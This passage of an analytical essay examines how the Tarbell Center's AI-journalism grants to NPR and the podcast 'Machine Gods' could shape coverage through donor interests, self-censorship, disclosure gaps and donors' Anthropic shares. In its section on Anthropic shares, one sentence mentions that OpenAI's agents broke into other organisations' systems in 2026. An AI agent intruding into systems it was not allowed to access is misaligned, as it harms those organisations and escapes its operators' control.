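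The center's record supports that view. Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with the center before, through his newsletter Platformer, and that the center had not interfered with editorial decisions. Abu-Fadel's summary does not describe the work, though outlets usually work with the center by hosting a Tarbell fellow. Newton would have known if the center had tried to change an article, and Roose would look foolish if his account turned out to be wrong.

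It is still second-hand testimony from someone whose company was receiving $480,000 from the center. It is useful mostly because it agrees with other accounts. Tani's 2025 sources on the fellowship described similar independence, and the center's critics have argued mainly about selection and disclosure.

Less is known about the donor firewall. It must allow some contact between donors and the center, because a charity has to talk to the people it asks for money. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, mentioned in his review on Manifund that he had spoken to Crosson for about an hour and a half, which is ordinary fundraising. Presumably donors may discuss the center's plans in general but not a particular fellow, grant or article. If the center published the rule, donors and staff would know exactly what they may discuss, and outsiders would know what counts as a breach.

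A newsroom also needs to separate the people who raise money from the people who decide what to cover. NPR is big enough to have different people do those jobs. Machine Gods Media cannot separate them because its two owners, Roose and Newton, also host its show and speak publicly about its grant. Whatever the center promises, they know who pays them and how much they would like the payments to continue. They have fewer bosses to please than most journalists, which protects them in another way.

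### Choice of subjects

None of the four safeguards stops the center from influencing what newsrooms cover, because that is the purpose of the fund. In Tarbell Grants' *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, an appeal for its smaller grants, the center told donors that it funds stories "that would otherwise go unreported". If that is true, the center changes the news even when it has no say in how the stories are written.

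This is not unusual. Dirt and many nonprofit newsrooms accept donations for coverage of particular topics as long as they keep editorial control. An editor who wanted an AI team before the center offered to pay for one loses no independence by applying. The risk is greater when a newsroom chooses a subject because funding is available for it.

A grant for coverage of one topic can go wrong even when the funder doesn't interfere. CJR's *For Nonprofit Newsrooms, Ethical Funding Is Essential* introduces the ethics of donor money with the case of "Pension Peril", a two-year series on a crisis in public employees' retirement benefits that PBS announced in 2013. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation had given the New York station WNET $3.5 million for the series. John Arnold, a former hedge fund manager, had also spent heavily on campaigns to cut public pensions. WNET returned the money after the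 journalist David Sirota drew attention to the connection in early 2014.

Viewers had reason to object to the series even if every report in it was accurate, because a donor who wanted pensions cut had paid for two years of programmes whose title assumed that pensions were the problem. A firewall would not have helped much, since the donor did not need to interfere with the scripts.

The comparison with the Tarbell Center is only partly fair. The center did not choose the subject of "Machine Gods" or of NPR's Power and Influence team, and neither has a title that assumes AI will end badly. The center also announced its grants and priorities in advance. But its donors care about AI policy much as the Arnold Foundation cared about pensions, and a series on the need for AI licensing, for example, would put a newsroom in WNET's position. An editor can avoid that by writing the proposal as a question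 to investigate and allowing for an answer the donors would dislike.

### Choice of recipients

The donor firewall is meant to stop donors from choosing who gets a grant. Outsiders cannot confirm that it does, but donors have less control over particular grants when they fund the whole organisation rather than a named project. Manifund's database lists Jaan Tallinn's $807,000 gift to the center in September 2026 as general support, which the center can spend as it likes.

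The newsroom firewall takes effect only after the center has decided whom to pay, so it does not keep the center's own preferences out of that decision or resolve Stephen Downes's objection about selection.

Newsrooms interview the fellowship candidates whom the Tarbell Center puts forward, which partly protects their editorial independence. An editor at Time or CBS News can turn down someone who seems to have a cause to promote.

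Institutional grants lack even that, because a newsroom applies with its own staff and plan, and the center alone decides. It could reject every proposal from a sceptic without breaking any of its four promises. The sums are also far larger than for reporting grants, so the selection matters more. Editors from outside the AI safety movement could sit on the panel that awards the grants, and the center could publish the subjects of the proposals it rejected. Either step would give critics better evidence than the rejection Alexander Muse expected for his own application.

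Newsrooms also have to choose which donors to accept. Tofel argues against vetting donors for their politics, so an editor following his rule could take money from the AI safety movement as readily as from its opponents. The rule is a good one for editors, because if they vetted donors they would have to endorse each one they kept, but it doesn't protect them from a funder who vets newsrooms.

### Self-censorship

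None of the safeguards on the center's list stops an editor from dropping an idea that might cost the newsroom its next grant. The editor can do this without breaching the firewalls, and there may then be no article to carry a notice.

The pressure depends on how much a recipient needs the money. NPR as a whole would survive the loss of $250,000, though the reporters whose jobs the grant pays for might still feel pressure. A new company with two owners and a $480,000 grant has more reason to worry. In both cases, the hope of renewal could discourage scrutiny of the center, Coefficient Giving or the groups Coefficient Giving supports, without softening coverage of OpenAI or Google.

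The center is in the same position with its own donors. Coefficient Giving made five of the 17 grants in Manifund's database, averaging $4.6 million each. The other recorded donors together have given the center $2.9 million since 2022, less than a third of what it has just pledged. A newsroom might well want to investigate how Coefficient Giving's money reaches think tanks and Senate offices. The center's staff would have to approve an investigation of their largest donor, and applicants who realize this may never propose one.

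Longer grants would relieve some of the pressure on newsrooms to please their funder. A newsroom that already has three years of money can risk displeasing its funder in the first two. A grant that the center has ruled out renewing would relieve more of the pressure, but the team might close when the grant ends. More donors with different views would help most, but the center's attempts to find them have raised little money.

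Self-censorship leaves few documents, so an outsider mostly has to look for stories that self-censoring reporters would avoid. If NPR used the center's money to investigate the AI safety movement's lobbying, that would show that its reporters felt free to do so. The absence of such an investigation would prove nothing, since editors do not have time for most possible stories.

### Research on foundation-funded journalism

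Academic work supports the distinction between interfering with articles and steering coverage. *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism*, by Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright (2019), is a study of nonprofit international news based on 74 interviews with journalists, people at foundations and intermediaries between them. Foundations did not try to influence the content directly, but their money changed what journalists did by giving them reasons to produce longer work on certain topics away from the daily news, and to take on tasks other than journalism.

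In *The New Advertisers* (2019), Patrick Ferrucci and Jacob Nelson, who also relied on interviews, compared foundations to advertisers. Newspapers long ago separated advertisers from reporters, which kept car companies from rewriting road tests, but papers still printed motoring sections. Foundations can similarly influence which subjects a newsroom covers, even when they respect that separation.

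These findings mostly fit the Tarbell Center's fund. Researchers identified longer work on a chosen topic as a side effect of foundation money, but paying for such work is the fund's stated aim. NPR's team may well produce more long investigations of AI than it would have without the grant, and many listeners would call that an improvement.

The comparison with humanitarian journalism is weaker in other respects. Nonprofit newsrooms that cover humanitarian crises often depend on a few foundations. NPR does not depend on the center in that way, though "Machine Gods" may be closer to that position in its first year. A foundation that pays for reporting on hunger also rarely has opponents who think hunger is exaggerated, whereas the center's donors take one side in a fierce political argument, and some of them have invested in a company that reporters will cover. The study found little interference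 by humanitarian funders, but that does not rule out interference by donors with more at stake.

Interviews are better at showing how a newsroom spends its time than at detecting pressure that people prefer not to admit or have stopped noticing. A journalist who has dropped certain ideas may sincerely report complete freedom. Roose's account of Newton's experience has the same weakness.

NPR's grant could be studied better because the Power and Influence team existed before the money arrived. A researcher could sort the team's stories by subject and by the kinds of people quoted, then compare the years before and after October 2026. Doing the same for teams at similar outlets without a grant would show how much of any change came from the news itself, which could be a large part in a year of frequent AI incidents.

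### How the first grantees disclose the money

The center announced the amounts of both grants, and Tani reported them in Semafor the same week. That informs people who read media news, but most of NPR's audience will hear about the center only if NPR or the hosts mention it.

NPR announced "Machine Gods" on 16 September, 18 days before Semafor reported the grant. In a later promotional email, NPR described the show's "AI realism" and promised to look at what AI companies are doing rather than what they say they are doing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Newsroom America's account of the email does not mention the center. Leaving the grant out of an advertisement is forgivable, but a notice would matter in episodes and their written descriptions, and neither Abu-Fadel nor Roush says whether the grantees agreed to include one.

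Newton already has a good model for disclosure. His September column was a farewell to his old podcast and hardly about Anthropic, but he still included a note that his fiancé works there and a link to his full ethics disclosure. Readers therefore don't have to trust his judgement about when the connection matters.

The podcast's hosts could read a similar notice aloud: "The Tarbell Center helps pay for this show. Its largest donor funds AI safety groups, and that donor's main backer was an early investor in Anthropic." This takes about ten seconds. They could put the longer version, with the amount, in each episode's written description.

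The notice's position matters because NPR sells sponsor-free listening through its subscription service, NPR+. If the notice were part of the sponsor messages, NPR+ subscribers would not hear it unless the hosts said it themselves.

Disclosure is harder for the Power and Influence team. Its grant supports coverage of AI, but the team covers politics and money more widely, and NPR may not be able to say which reports the grant paid for. Audiences would soon ignore a notice that appeared on everything. A notice only on articles by newly hired reporters would not account for the editor who assigns them. The most useful rule would be to disclose the grant in each report about AI companies, AI policy or the AI safety movement, whoever wrote it.

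NPR at least has a public editor, whose job is to examine such decisions. She has already written about the unusual business arrangement behind "Machine Gods", and listeners can complain to her about the grants. The other outlets that win money from the fund may not have a public editor.

Disclosure can also lapse when a journalist changes jobs. Suppose the reporter at the Harbor Daily leaves after a year for a larger paper that has never heard of the Alder Fund. The center asks newsrooms to disclose the support they receive, but the new paper receives none. Readers of the reporter's first big article about AI regulation would probably still like to know who paid the reporter's salary the year before. Journalists can address this by keeping a public list of past grants, much as Newton keeps an ethics page.

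### Distant risks and present harms

Some critics suspect that AI safety money draws attention towards speculative disasters and away from people AI is hurting now. The Pulitzer Center came close to saying this when it complained of "extinction narratives" and presented its own fellowship as an alternative.

The fund's priorities do not fully support this. Seven of the eight concern things reporters can investigate today, including lobbying, the labour market and past incidents. Only "AI's transformative potential" is mainly about the future. In its appeal for its reporting grants, the center also offered money for work on "current & future harms".

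However, that appeal referred more narrowly to harms "from frontier models". Much less advanced systems can also ruin a family, such as a city's software for detecting benefit fraud or a police force's face recognition system. The center gave such subjects more room in its calls for reporting grants, which Roush published, than in the new fund's list, which leaves out AI in government and the military.

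The money seems to favour the most advanced systems over the ordinary ones that governments and employers already use. That fits both the donors' concerns and the news, since the frontier companies are now enormous and their products reach over a billion people. A critic who cares about welfare algorithms could reasonably say that the fund offers them little, but it would be wrong to say that it pays only for stories about the end of the world.

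Journalists can apply to both the Tarbell Center and the Pulitzer Center, which pays for reporting on government algorithms, but NPR's one Tarbell grant is larger than the Pulitzer Center's nine fellowships combined. The Tarbell Center can reply that no single funder has to cover everything, which would be a fair answer if the two kinds of funding were roughly similar in size. An editor who can get half a million dollars for a team on frontier companies but $25,000 for a reporter on benefit algorithms will not feel entirely free to choose between them.

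The later grants could narrow this gap, because a proposal about government software might still be funded under policy or accountability. It would be a good sign if a team covering AI in hospitals or courts received a grant in the December round.

### Donors with Anthropic shares

Two and a half weeks before the pledge, Crozier alleged in the Washington Examiner that Anthropic's allies finance several groups that warn of AI's dangers. The same charge against the new fund would be that people with Anthropic shares are paying journalists to investigate Anthropic's competitors.

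The people behind nearly all of the center's recorded money did invest early in Anthropic, but the rest of the accusation is weaker. The priority list covers frontier AI companies in general, including Anthropic, one of the biggest. Tarbell fellows have published scoops that embarrassed it. Much of the coverage that AI safety donors hope for could also cost Anthropic money, since a law that restricts the training of dangerous models would apply to it too. Strict rules can protect a rich company from smaller rivals, but an investor who wanted only to raise the value of Anthropic's shares would have more reliable ways to do it than a grant to public radio.

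The conflict of interest remains whatever the donors intend, and Anthropic's November listing has made it easier to see. Its shares now have a public price, and a damaging report about OpenAI might raise that price the same day. The listing also lets early investors sell, which will shrink the conflict for any who do, but readers would need to know which of them have sold.

The center's safeguards handle this badly. A donor firewall can stop Moskovitz or Tallinn from asking for a story about OpenAI. The donor list names them or their foundations, but readers won't learn from the name "Coefficient Giving" that anyone involved owned part of an AI company. Even the Center for Public Integrity's stricter rule would fail here, because it applied when a story mentioned a funder, and an article about OpenAI has no reason to mention Coefficient Giving.

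A rule for this case would have to cover the donor's investments as well as the donor's identity. Before publishing a report on any frontier AI company, the newsroom would check whether the center's main donors hold shares in that company or a rival, and tell readers if they do. The center could collect that information more easily than its grantees. It could ask its largest donors once a year and publish the answers beside the donor list.

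Comparing how grantees cover OpenAI and Anthropic would help to settle whether the shares affect the coverage. The comparison would have to allow for differences in what the companies did. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, for example, so a reporter might write more about OpenAI because it made more news. The better measure is whether the same reporters pursue both companies with equal effort when both do something similar, such as loosening a safety commitment or lobbying against a bill.

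The second episode of "Machine Gods" is an early example of why disclosure matters. Its guests were two safety researchers who had been fired by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and were critical of it. The host was engaged to an Anthropic employee, and the programme had a grant from a center whose largest donor has ties to Anthropic's early investors. Listeners deserved to hear about both connections before the interview began.
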